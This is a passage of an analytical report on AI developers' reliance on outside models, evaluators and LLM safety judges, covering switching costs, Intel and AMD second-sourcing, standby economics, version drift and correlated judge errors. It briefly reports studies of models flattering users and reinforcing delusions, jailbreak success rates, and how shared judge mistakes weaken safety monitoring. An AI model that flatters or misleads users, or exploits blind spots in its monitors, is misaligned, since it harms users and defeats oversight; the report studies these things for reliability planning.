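Changing evaluators takes less computing than changing models, but it involves more waiting. Before testing can start, lawyers have to agree on confidentiality, liability and what the evaluator may publish. The developer's security team also has to decide who will have access to an unreleased model, possibly one without its usual refusals, and how they will reach it.

A client that switches evaluators probably won't get a copy of the old evaluator's private test set. The test is useful because developers haven't seen the questions and so can't train on them, even by accident, which gives the evaluator a good reason not to share it. Without a copy, the client can't directly check whether the new evaluator's test is as hard.

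This makes the results difficult to compare. Suppose last year's model solved 12 of the old evaluator's 40 hacking tasks, or 30 percent, and this year's model solves 22 of the new evaluator's 50, or 44 percent. Either the model has become better at hacking or the tasks are easier. The new evaluator can find out by also testing last year's model. If that model solves 21 of the 50 tasks, or 42 percent, then nearly all the apparent increase came from the change of test. The developer has to pay for this extra round and must still have last year's model in working order. If its safety framework requires stronger safeguards once a model solves half of the old evaluator's tasks, the developer also has to choose a new limit.

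An evaluator may depend on the developer just as heavily. If it has built a secure facility and custom tests for one developer, it loses most of that investment when the developer leaves. This makes it risky for either side to threaten to walk away. But it also gives the evaluator a reason to avoid upsetting the developer, which is bad for anyone relying on its verdict.

### Intel, AMD and the 386

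Buyers of computer chips routinely insisted on a second source to avoid lock-in. In the Computer History Museum's *Intel 386 Microprocessor Sole Source Decision Oral History Panel* (2008), former Intel executives explain how the practice arose. Much of the early chip business was military, the chips were unreliable, and supply was uneven. A machine with 10,000 components would stop working if one failed. In the 1970s, computer makers copied the military and often refused to design a machine around a chip that only one company made.

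Jack Carsten, who ran Intel's components business, recalled that sellers got around this by finding "paper sources", companies that would announce plans to make a chip but never manage to ship it. Intel later suffered from this itself. Mostek, Siemens and Fujitsu had all agreed to be second sources for its 8086 processor. In late 1980, Mostek's chief executive called Carsten to say that Mostek was switching to a rival chip from Motorola and would announce it the next day. Siemens and Fujitsu turned out to be unable to make the 8086 even with Intel's help, so Intel had no second source.

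IBM had meanwhile chosen a version of the 8086 for its first personal computer, and its purchasing department wanted a second supplier for the chip. Carsten remembered IBM refusing to start production without one. His colleague Dave House thought IBM's pressure came later, once the computer was selling well. In February 1982, Intel signed an agreement with a smaller chip maker, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD).

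The Supreme Court of California's *Advanced Micro Devices, Inc. v. Intel Corp* (1994) describes the terms of the companies' agreement. For ten years, each company could become a second source for chips that the other offered, and a formula based on a chip's size and complexity set its value in exchange. AMD could get the 8086 for cash, but it had to earn later chips by developing products that Intel accepted. AMD gave up a partnership with another chip maker, Zilog, to sign. It had been unhappy with an earlier second-source agreement with Intel and wanted to be sure it wouldn't be cut off from future generations of chips.

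In mid-1984, Intel decided to accept no more products from AMD because it wanted to be the only maker of its next processor, the 80386 (386). It kept the decision secret because it feared customers would be less willing to adopt the 386 if they knew there would be only one supplier. AMD went on believing in the agreement for about two years. By then Intel had less need of a partner. According to the Computer History Museum's summary of the panel, manufacturing had become more reliable, Intel could use its own duplicate factories as a kind of internal second source, and the IBM PC had created strong demand for the new chip.

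AMD had to copy the 386 by studying finished chips. It could have started in July 1986 but delayed, and did not release its version until March 1991. After four and a half years on the dispute, an arbitrator found that Intel had acted in bad faith, but that the contract had never obliged Intel to accept the products that would have earned AMD the 386. He blamed AMD's "inertia" for much of the delay and refused to award it $268 million in lost profits. For the bad faith, he gave AMD one dollar and a free licence to any Intel technology in AMD's version of the chip. The court upheld that licence by four votes to three in December 1994. The ruling was expected to have little effect on the chip market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Suffers New Setback in Latest Court Decision on Arbitration Case* (1994).

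A computer maker that chose Intel in 1982 because AMD was a second source had only one supplier for the 386 for more than five years. The agreement between Intel and AMD covered existing chips and left later ones to negotiation, much as OpenAI's notice to Cursor covered only existing models. Mostek's departure illustrates the risk of relying on a backup that has never done the job. A developer takes the same risk if it lists a second judge in its plans but has never run its prompts through that judge.

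In 1983, IBM protected itself by negotiating the right to make Intel's processors for its own computers, in return for promising to buy a certain share of the processors it needed from Intel. An AI developer could get similar protection by negotiating the right to run a provider's model on its own machines, but few developers are large enough to be offered that.

### Why a seller might invite a competitor

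Intel recruited AMD because a second source made customers more willing to buy. *Licensing to Enhance Demand for New Technologies* (Shepard, 1987) models why this works. In the model, buyers can write a price into a contract but not a level of quality. A single seller could promise high quality and then deliver less, so buyers hesitate. If the seller licenses a competitor, both have to keep quality up or lose customers, which makes the promise credible. Demand may rise enough to offset any extra cost of having two producers.

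Farrell and Gallini (1988), in *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, apply similar reasoning to price. A customer might have to spend $500,000 on setup before using a product that is worth $900,000 to it and costs the seller $100,000 to supply. Once the customer has paid for the setup, a monopolist can charge almost $900,000. The customer expects this and never starts. If a licensed competitor will hold the later price to around $100,000, the customer gains about $300,000, and the seller can take part of that as an upfront fee. Farrell and Gallini find that a monopolist gains from this kind of commitment when setup costs are large, but can typically earn as much without it when they are small.

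Most model providers probably don't have enough to gain from licensing their models to a rival. A provider would invite a competitor to win customers who would otherwise stay away. So far customers haven't stayed away, despite large setup costs in some jobs and contracts that can't fully specify how well a model will grade answers or write code. Cursor, for example, became one of OpenAI's biggest customers even though its contract let OpenAI leave after a change of owner. Licensing a model would also mean handing over the weights, which providers try hard to protect.

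Some providers sell one model through several cloud companies, which resembles second sourcing. This helps when one cloud has an outage or runs short of capacity, although the other hosts couldn't supply all the Claude capacity that Windsurf needed. It helps much less when the provider retires the model or a government bans it, because the model then disappears from every host. It amounts to the commitment that Farrell and Gallini describe only if the hosts can set their own prices and the provider can't take the model back.

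An open-weight model comes much closer. Any company with suitable hardware can offer it, so its maker can't later raise the price far above what other hosts charge. A developer that keeps its own copy doesn't need a host at all. But publishing one model doesn't commit the maker to publishing the next, so customers could be denied the next model's weights, as Intel denied AMD the 386 design. And because every host runs the same weights, changing hosts won't fix an error in the model. The developer would then need a different model, open or closed, that it has already tested on the job.

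### When a standby pays

A standby is a second source that the developer keeps ready but uses little. Whether it is worth paying for depends on p, the probability of losing the main supplier in a given year; L, the cost of each week without a working replacement; T₀, the exit time in weeks without preparation; T₁, the exit time in weeks with a standby; and c, the yearly cost of the standby.

Without a standby, the expected yearly loss is p × L × T₀. With one, it is p × L × T₁, plus c, which the developer pays whether or not anything happens. The standby is therefore worth having if

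p × L × (T₀ − T₁) > c

Suppose a developer has a 10 percent chance of losing its judge each year, and each week of delay to a release costs it $400,000. Finding and checking a new judge would take 12 weeks from scratch, or 2 weeks with a standby. The standby would save 10 weeks of delay, for an expected saving of 0.1 × 10 × $400,000, so the developer should be willing to pay up to $400,000 a year for it.

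| Yearly chance of losing the supplier | Most the standby is worth per year |
|---|---|
| 2% | $80,000 |
| 5% | $200,000 |
| 10% | $400,000 |
| 20% | $800,000 |

Nobody knows p precisely, so it is often easier to calculate the value of p at which a standby breaks even. A standby that costs $150,000 a year breaks even when p is $150,000 ÷ $4,000,000, or 3.75 percent. The developer then only has to judge whether its chance of losing the supplier is clearly above or below that.

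For the small developer, a week's delay might cost $50,000, and a standby might cut the time needed to switch from six weeks to one, saving $250,000. At the same 10 percent yearly chance of having to switch, the standby is worth only $25,000 a year. That would pay for a few weeks of one employee's time, which may be enough to run a second judge on a sample of answers before each release but not to maintain a complete duplicate system.

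The rule assumes that the supplier disappears without warning. A standby is worth much less if the supplier gives notice. With ten weeks' notice, the unprepared developer in the main example is without a judge for two weeks and the prepared one for none, so the standby saves two weeks instead of ten. If the 10 percent chance of loss is made up of a 3 percent chance of sudden loss and a 7 percent chance of loss with ten weeks' notice, the standby is worth 0.03 × $400,000 × 10 + 0.07 × $400,000 × 2, or $176,000. A developer that counts planned retirements in p without allowing for the notice will spend too much. The standby is also worth less if it might fail at the same time as the main supplier.

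L is hard to estimate for some jobs. If a developer stops its AI agents whenever the monitor is down, L is the value of the work they would have done. If the developer lets them carry on, L has to include the damage they might do unwatched, and any estimate of that is mostly guesswork. For an evaluator, L may be close to zero if the framework allows release without an outside test. Under the formula, a second evaluator would then not be worth paying for, even though the public would bear the risk.

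A standby can also improve the developer's bargaining position. In Farrell and Klemperer's model, a locked-in buyer pays a premium equal to its switching cost. If a standby cuts that cost from $60,000 to $10,000, the second-year price falls from $160,000 to $110,000. Adding this saving of $50,000 a year to the left side of the rule makes a standby costing $430,000 a year worth buying in the main example, where it wasn't before. But a seller that expects the developer to set up a standby will offer a smaller first-year discount, so the full gain goes to a developer that is already locked in. A developer that pays the public list price probably gains nothing, because it has no price to negotiate.

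### Reasons not to pay for one

Leaving a supplier may be getting cheaper. A coding agent can rewrite the software that connects a developer to a model, and Replit already routes work among models from several companies. If an unprepared developer in the main example needed 4 weeks to leave rather than 12, the standby would be worth $80,000 a year instead of $400,000.

How much faster switching will become depends on the job. Klotz notes that operating and maintaining software is commonly thought to account for 60 to 80 percent of its lifetime cost, so cheaper coding reduces only the smaller part. Similarly, an agent can connect a new judge, but people still have to spend weeks checking the judge's grades. Klotz also expects software vendors to use AI to tailor their products more closely to each customer's work, which would make leaving harder. Falling migration costs are therefore a better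 argument against keeping a standby coding agent than against keeping a standby judge.

A developer that splits its spending may also lose a volume discount. Grigolon and Sovinsky (2026) study Intel's deals with PC manufacturers from late 2002 to 2007, when AMD was its main competitor. The deals included conditional rebates and contracts based on Intel's share of a manufacturer's purchases. Suppose a provider offers a developer 15 percent off a $2 million yearly bill for sending it at least 95 percent of its work. The developer keeps the discount if it sends 2 percent of the work to a standby. If it sends a fifth, to make sure the standby's capacity is available, it loses the $300,000 discount, which is three quarters of what the standby was worth in the main example.

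Taking the discount can make sense for each buyer but hurt buyers as a group. Grigolon and Sovinsky focus on AMD's viability, including its ability to supply chips and invest. If most large customers accept a discount for near-exclusive use of one provider, the other providers may not earn enough to remain good substitutes. A customer that later wants to switch could then have no equally good alternative.

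The largest cost may be lost quality, which never appears on a bill. To keep its work portable, a developer might use only the features that both models share and give up whatever its main model does best. If a week of the system's work is worth $400,000, a 2 percent drop in quality costs about $416,000 a year, slightly more than the value of the standby in the main example. The developer would lose that amount every year to guard against an event it expects once in ten years. It can avoid most of the loss by writing separate prompts for each model and using all of the main model's features, but then someone has to maintain both sets of prompts, and that time counts toward c.

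## What happens when the provider changes the model?

A developer that never switches providers can still end up with a different model, because the provider can change it. The small developer spent six weeks checking its judge, and has assumed in every release decision since that the judge still grades the same way.

### What can change behind the same name

Customers choose a model by putting its name in their requests. Some names refer to a snapshot, a fixed and dated version. Others are aliases, which the provider can point to a newer version. An alias saves customers the work of updating the name, but they may not find out when the version changes.

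A model's behavior can change greatly while its alias stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested the OpenAI alias gpt-5-chat-latest in early October 2025. Another model played a troubled or conspiratorial user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, and a dated version of GPT-5 graded the replies. The researchers compared these grades with an earlier benchmark's results for the same alias and opening prompts. In mid-August, the model had flattered users, reinforced their delusions or otherwise behaved badly about ten times as often as it had pushed back or suggested getting help. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed. Differences in how the two teams ran the test probably don't explain the reversal, because a second alias, for the older GPT-4o, behaved about the same in both months.

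A snapshot should protect a customer from this kind of change because it fixes the model's weights. But the provider also controls other parts of the system, including the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message) and any filter that blocks or replaces answers. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o misbehaved nearly twice as much through the API as on the ChatGPT website, where it referred users to help 40 times as often. If the two are the same model, as OpenAI's documentation indicates, the difference comes from something other than the weights.

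The provider may also route requests among several models. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (Afridi, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI describes GPT-5 as a system with a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. If OpenAI adjusts the router, some requests will go to a different model even if neither model has changed.

How much a model reasons before answering can affect its safety. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open-weight model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model behaved as though all the advice had been correct, even when three quarters of it was harmful. With reasoning off, the same weights produced more bad answers as the harmful share rose. The results of a safety test run with reasoning on may therefore not hold after someone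 turns the reasoning down to save money. Kaplan caused this change deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that providers' updates do the same.

### Three bugs in how Anthropic ran Claude

In August and September 2025, many customers got worse answers from Claude although Anthropic had not released a new model. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that ran Claude.

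The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected only 0.8 percent of the model's requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how Anthropic spread work across its servers made it much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of requests went to the wrong servers. The fault affected some customers more than others, because a conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there.

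On 25 August, a faulty setting on another group of servers made several Claude models occasionally output very unlikely tokens, which could put a Thai word in an English answer or an obvious syntax error in a program.

The third fault came from an attempted repair. Claude writes each token by calculating how probable every possible next token is, then picking one at random from the likely ones. In 2024, Anthropic had found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token, and had added a workaround. In late August 2025, it deployed what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as whether engineers had turned on debugging tools, and the same prompt could work once and fail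 the next time.

A snapshot would not have protected customers from these faults, because the faults weren't in the model's weights. A different cloud host would have helped, since the misrouting peaked at 0.18 percent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 percent on Google's, and the other two faults affected neither service. A second host for the same model can therefore protect against a mistake in how the provider runs it.

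Suppose the small developer had used Sonnet 4 as its judge that month to grade 20,000 answers, 120 of them unsafe. Working normally, the judge flags 95 percent of the unsafe answers, or 114, which is over the limit of 100. If it flagged only half of them when requests were misrouted, which is a guess, then the worst hour's misrouting rate of 16 percent would reduce the count to about 105. The count would fall below 100 only if more than about 26 percent of requests were misrouted. An average customer would still have stopped the release even in the worst hour, but a customer whose requests kept returning to the wrong servers might have released the model.

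Anthropic's own tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic began investigating in late August, after users' complaints had accumulated. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted a 9 September notice in which Anthropic dated the Sonnet 4 problem from 5 August to 4 September and said it had affected "a small percentage" of requests. Anthropic published its full account on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began. That account included the figure of 16 percent and showed that the repair released on 4 September did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, or Amazon's until 18 September. A developer that relied on the earlier notice and treated grading from 5 September onward as unaffected could still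 have had some requests misrouted.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

The best-known study of changes between versions is now mostly of historical interest, but the argument over it is still useful. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. In one task, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent in June, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent. The prompt told the models to think step by step, but in June GPT-4 skipped the steps and called about 99 percent of the numbers composite (not prime). Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

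In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the first version of the study, which used only prime numbers, had measured a change in behaviour and not a loss of capability. They tested 500 composite numbers without small factors and found that GPT-4's March version called almost every number prime, while its June version called almost every number composite, so neither was really checking for divisors. The revised study added composite numbers, and the March version still scored 84 percent. This doesn't answer the objection, because many of the added numbers were easy to recognise as composite, such as 16,450, which is even.

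The study's programming test supports the objection too. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's solutions that ran as delivered fell from 52 percent to 10 percent. The June version added formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed the marks, 70 percent of the June solutions passed, so GPT-4 had improved at programming.

But a customer's software would have nearly stopped working if it sent those answers straight to a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, and say that a change in behaviour can hurt users about as much as a loss of capability. A developer that relies on a judge depends on how the judge behaves under one particular prompt. A different prompt that would restore the old grades is of little help unless the developer notices the change and has time to find that prompt.

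### Better on average, worse on some cases

GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the US medical licensing exam fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 percent between the two snapshots, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. Some changes corrected old mistakes and others introduced new ones, so the drop in accuracy reflects only the net effect.

A negative flip is a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. If a model handles 80 of 100 test cases correctly and its update handles 85, the change might consist of 11 positive flips and 6 negative ones (80 + 11 − 6 = 85). The negative flip rate is the share of previously correct cases that the update gets wrong, here 6 ÷ 80, or 7.5 percent.

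A developer that looks only at the averages will see a 5-point improvement and miss six new failures. Those six might be scattered and harmless, or they might all involve requests for help with growing a pathogen, in which case the developer may well prefer the old version. The improvement could also be due to chance. If each of the 17 changed cases had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 6 would happen about one time in three.

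In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied five updates to small open-weight models, and every update raised average accuracy. The old versions had solved between 43 and 125 of 164 programming problems, and each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems its predecessor had solved. These failures, called negative flips, made up at least 8 percent of the problems each old version had solved.

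They also tried to predict the flips, so that a customer could send risky requests back to the old model. No single warning sign worked for every task and update. They discuss three examples of sending back 10 percent of requests, and only one produced a clear net gain, of 1.8 points, because the old model also gets some cases wrong that the new one gets right. Most customers couldn't use the method, since the warning signs come from internal numbers that providers of closed models don't reveal, and the provider may have withdrawn the old version. Any customer can instead rerun a saved set of cases and read the ones that flipped.

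### When the judge changes

An update to a judge affects the developer's evidence about its own system, and can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose the old judge passed 90 of 100 stored answers from the developer's old system. After the provider updates the judge, the developer has its new system answer the same prompts, and the new judge passes 87. The system appears to have become slightly worse, but the new judge passes only 84 of the stored answers, so under the same judge the system has improved from 84 to 87.

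The apparent fall combines a change in the system with a change in the judge:

87 − 90 = (87 − 84) + (84 − 90) = 3 − 6 = −3

The old judge gave the old system's answers a score of 90, and the new judge gives the same answers 84, so the judge became 6 points stricter. The new system scores 87 with the new judge, a gain of 3 points. A developer that kept only the old score of 90 can't separate the two changes, because it no longer has the old answers to rescore with the new judge.

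The stored answers should also have labels from people, since the two judges' totals don't show which judge is right. Suppose people read the 100 answers and marked 85 safe and 15 unsafe:

| | Safe answers passed (of 85) | Unsafe answers passed (of 15) | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| New judge | 82 | 2 | 84 |

Here the new judge is stricter mostly because it catches 13 of the 15 unsafe answers, while the old one caught 9. Without the labels, the developer couldn't tell whether the new judge was catching more unsafe answers or rejecting more safe ones.

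Adding a fixed correction, such as 6 points, to every score from a new judge often fails because the shift in scores can vary with the model and the material being judged. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared the scores that older and newer versions of three open-weight models gave the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than the older one by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma model was stricter on a small set of specially chosen proposals but showed no clear shift on a larger set.

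A prompt that had worked well with a Mistral model stopped working after what looked like a minor update. The newer version gave 93 percent of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote comments tailored to each proposal, and all its answers were in the correct format, so a developer checking for errors would have found none. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in the newer version's scores but made no difference to the older version.

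The remedy depends on what has changed. If the new judge scores everything a little higher or lower, the developer can correct for that. If it ranks the answers differently, the developer has to grade the old answers again, because no formula applied to the old scores will reproduce the new order. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score can't be used until someone finds a prompt that works. Even for Qwen, which mostly showed a simple shift, 37 percent of the proposals in the top 30 percent changed, although some would have changed if the same version had graded twice. Zhang and Yang propose checking about 200 known items before trusting a new judge. They set the check's thresholds after seeing some of their data, but it gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of models. They studied research proposals, so the shifts may be much larger or smaller for safety grading.

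### Building a useful set of stored answers

The small developer would do better to test the judge on 200 answers that people have labelled unsafe than on a random sample of old answers. If 0.6 percent of answers are unsafe, 500 random ones would contain about three unsafe answers, far too few to measure what share the judge catches. With 200 unsafe answers, a judge that catches 95 percent would flag about 190 and one that catches 80 percent would flag about 160, which is a large enough difference to notice easily.

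The developer can then correct its release rule. The limit of 0.5 percent was set for a judge that caught 95 percent of unsafe answers. For a judge that catches 80 percent, the equivalent limit is 0.5 × 80 ÷ 95, or about 0.42 percent. A result of 0.48 percent from the updated judge would therefore block the release, as 0.57 percent from the old judge would have.

This correction doesn't account for false alarms, which staff can't measure with the 200 unsafe answers. If the judge wrongly flags even 1 percent of the safe answers, that adds nearly 200 to a count that should be around 100. Staff can remove these false alarms by reading everything the judge flags, which is a manageable few hundred answers instead of 20,000. The correction is also accurate only if the judge catches the same share of the new system's unsafe answers as of the stored ones. A new system may fail in new ways, so staff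 should label some of its answers and add them to the set each time.

A judge's grades may also vary when the model hasn't changed. Kaplan recommends a null test, which compares two samples from an unchanged model to see how much they differ by chance. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey differed by 2.8 percent between two runs of the March version and by 7.0 percent between two runs of the June version, compared with 27 percent between the versions. If the developer's old judge grades 100 answers twice and five of the grades change, a difference between judges on six answers is weak evidence of an update.

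Stored answers are also useful for a product that a judge monitors every day. When the scores fall, the team has to work out whether the product or the judge has changed. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the current judge regularly grade a fixed set of human-labeled answers, mixed in with the new ones. Changes to the product can't affect the scores on the fixed set, so a shift there must come from the judge. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in all 60 runs. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter grading prompt, it did so in 110 of 120 runs.

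The method accounts for the team checking the results constantly. An ordinary test with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm is fine if the team runs it once, but over 30 independent checks the chance of at least one false alarm is 79 percent. Li found that the usual practice of repeating such a test on recent scores raised false alarms in 75 percent of cases where nothing had changed.

### A second source can go out of date

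Updates can also make a standby judge a poor substitute for the main one. Suppose that in April the developer's main judge and its standby each pass 90 of the 100 stored answers and disagree on only a few, so the developer records the standby as qualified. In July the main judge's provider updates it, and it now passes 84. In September the standby's provider updates that judge too, and it now passes 93. If the main judge disappears in October, the developer switches to a standby that is 9 points more lenient, and the developer's system suddenly appears much safer.

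Either update alone would have broken the match. Qualifying a second source means qualifying one version of a model as a substitute for one version of another, so the result needs an expiry date. An open-weight standby on the developer's own machines stays qualified longer because nobody else can update it, but the developer still has to compare it with the main judge each time that judge is updated.

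A standby judge is worth less if its qualification has expired. In the earlier example, a standby that cut the exit time from 12 weeks to 2 was worth $400,000 a year. If the developer has to check it again after the main judge disappears, and the exit then takes 8 weeks, the standby saves only 4 weeks and is worth 0.1 × 4 × $400,000, or $160,000 a year. The developer should count regular retesting as part of the standby's yearly cost. With a labelled set already in place, each retest might take a few days, mostly spent reading the answers on which the judges disagree. Two judges that agree closely may still share biases, so the developer should also compare each of them with the human labels.

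### When to test again

A developer can't retest everything every day, but some occasions clearly call for it:

- Before a release decision. The judge should grade the stored set just before and just after it grades the new system, in case it changes partway through.
- When the provider announces a new version, or moves an alias to one.
- When the developer changes its own prompt, the model's reasoning setting or the cloud host.
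- When scores move without an obvious cause, or other customers start to complain. In August 2025, users noticed Claude's problems before Anthropic's tests did.

The first of these matters most for a judge because it doesn't depend on an announcement. The developer needs something closer to Li's method for a monitor that runs all day.

### Staying on an old snapshot

A developer can avoid many of these changes by staying on a snapshot for as long as the provider offers it. This keeps a judge's scores comparable from year to year, which is a strong reason to do it. The developer should still run the stored set, since the serving software can still change.

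Keeping an old version also keeps its faults. Chen and colleagues put 100 sensitive questions to GPT-4 using a well-known jailbreak. The March version answered 78 percent of them and the June version 31 percent. A company that kept the March version in a public product for stability would also have kept its weaker protection against the jailbreak. An older version can also be a worse judge. In two of the three pairs of versions that Zhang and Yang compared, the newer one was much better at telling sound proposals from flawed ones.

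The provider will also retire the snapshot eventually. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor complained that OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months. A developer that ignores new versions until the retirement notice arrives has to do all its checking before the provider's deadline. It is usually better for the developer to compare the old and new versions early and switch once it understands the differences.

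While both versions are available, the developer could also be tempted to use whichever one gives the answer it wants. If the old judge reports 0.57 percent, the new one reports 0.48 percent, and the limit lies between them, only the new result would allow the release. The developer should choose which version to use, and set the limit for it, before seeing either result.

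## Do two models or evaluators fail independently?

A backup supplier is worth paying for only if it works when the main one doesn't. Both may become unavailable at once, or both may stay online and make the same mistake. Protecting against one problem often doesn't protect against the other. Running the same model on a second host helps in an outage, but the model will make the same mistakes there. Two unrelated models in one data centre may catch some of each other's mistakes, but a power failure would stop both.

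### Losing both suppliers at once

Marciniak points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) that models that look like alternatives may depend on the same cloud provider or chipmaker. Shelby adds that even fewer companies control the infrastructure behind the leading models than control the models themselves. One government can also affect several providers, as the US government did with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6.

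Neither Marciniak nor Shelby counts how often two providers have failed together. A developer can get a rough idea by comparing the dates in the providers' outage logs and asking each one which clouds it uses. The logs won't help much with government orders, which are too rare to show a pattern.

The standby rule needs a correction for joint losses. Let q be the chance that the standby is unavailable too, given that the main supplier has gone. The standby is then worth having if

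(1 − q) × p × L × (T₀ − T₁) > c

In the earlier example, the standby saved an expected $400,000 a year. If q is 30 percent, the saving falls to 0.7 × $400,000, or $280,000. A standby that costs $150,000 a year then breaks even when the yearly chance of losing the main supplier is 5.4 percent, up from 3.75 percent.

A q as high as 30 percent would have to come from a shared cause. If the suppliers failed independently and the standby had a 10 percent chance of disappearing in any given year, its chance of disappearing during a particular ten weeks would be only about 2 percent.

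### Missing the same cases

Suppose the small developer has two judges read every answer, and treats an answer as unsafe if either judge flags it. An unsafe answer then gets through only if both judges miss it. Let p now stand for the share of unsafe answers that each judge misses, and r for the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

p² + r × p(1 − p)

If two judges each miss a fraction p of the answers, chance alone would lead both to miss the same answer p² of the time. If they always missed the same answers, that overlap would be p, which is p(1 − p) more than chance. The correlation r is the fraction of that extra overlap that actually occurs.

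If each judge misses 5 percent, the formula gives these results for the developer's 120 unsafe answers:

| Correlation r | Share that both judges miss | Unsafe answers that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.7% | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 3.2 |
| 1 | 5% | 6.0 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 between two judges' errors nearly triples the misses they share, compared with independence. At 0.5, adding the second judge still cuts misses roughly in half, which may be worth paying for, but a developer that assumed independence would expect a twentyfold reduction.

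### The theory of monoculture

Researchers use the word "monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, much as a region that plants one variety of potato can lose its whole crop to one disease. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled this mathematically. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would, because its failures affect all of them at once.

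For example, fifty developers might each choose between a popular judge that misses 5 percent of dangerous request types and a judge of their own that misses 7 percent. Each developer would miss fewer types with the popular judge. But if that judge misses a particular way of asking for a poison recipe, all fifty products may supply the recipe. If the developers used fifty independent judges, typically only three or four of the judges would miss it.

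Bommasani and colleagues (2022) proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, that systems built from the same models or training data tend to fail the same people, so one applicant might be unable to get an interview anywhere. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) simulated this with real CVs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Each employer picked a language model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had chosen independently. Some of the applicants without interviews may not have suited any of the jobs.

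Monoculture also had benefits in the simulation. When every employer used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because they had more offers to choose from. Employers hired the best people when they used the newest models. These models made more similar mistakes than a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy outweighed that. A developer choosing a second judge faces the same trade-off between a judge that is more accurate and one whose mistakes differ more from the first judge's.

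### Measuring shared mistakes

Two models that are right 95 percent of the time will agree on most questions because both are usually right. To find out whether they share mistakes, researchers have to separate this agreement from any agreement that the models' accuracy doesn't explain.

Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, Helm, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. Random choice among the three wrong options would produce a match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60 percent of the time. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random choice. Models from the same company matched more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different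 companies.

As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so random choice is a low baseline for agreement. A developer also cannot use the 60 percent as r in the formula above, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two judges that can only answer "safe" or "unsafe" always agree when both are wrong, since only one wrong answer is available. The developer needs to know how often both judges are wrong.

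Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure closer to r. It builds on an older one called error consistency. If two independent models are each right 90 percent of the time, both will be right on 81 percent of questions and both wrong on 1 percent, so their results match on 82 percent by chance. If they actually match on 91 percent, they have covered half the distance from 82 to 100:

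(0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

For two models with the same accuracy, this number equals r. Goel and colleagues adapted it to multiple-choice questions by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and by using the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. They called this CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

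Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each judge was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula gives a similar ratio. With an error rate of p = 0.08 and a correlation of r = 0.56, two judges both err on 4.8 percent of pairs, compared with 0.64 percent if their errors were independent. Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much. Across six leading models, the correlation averaged 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google.

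*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of shared failure than they appear, because the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently.

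### Hard questions or shared flaws?

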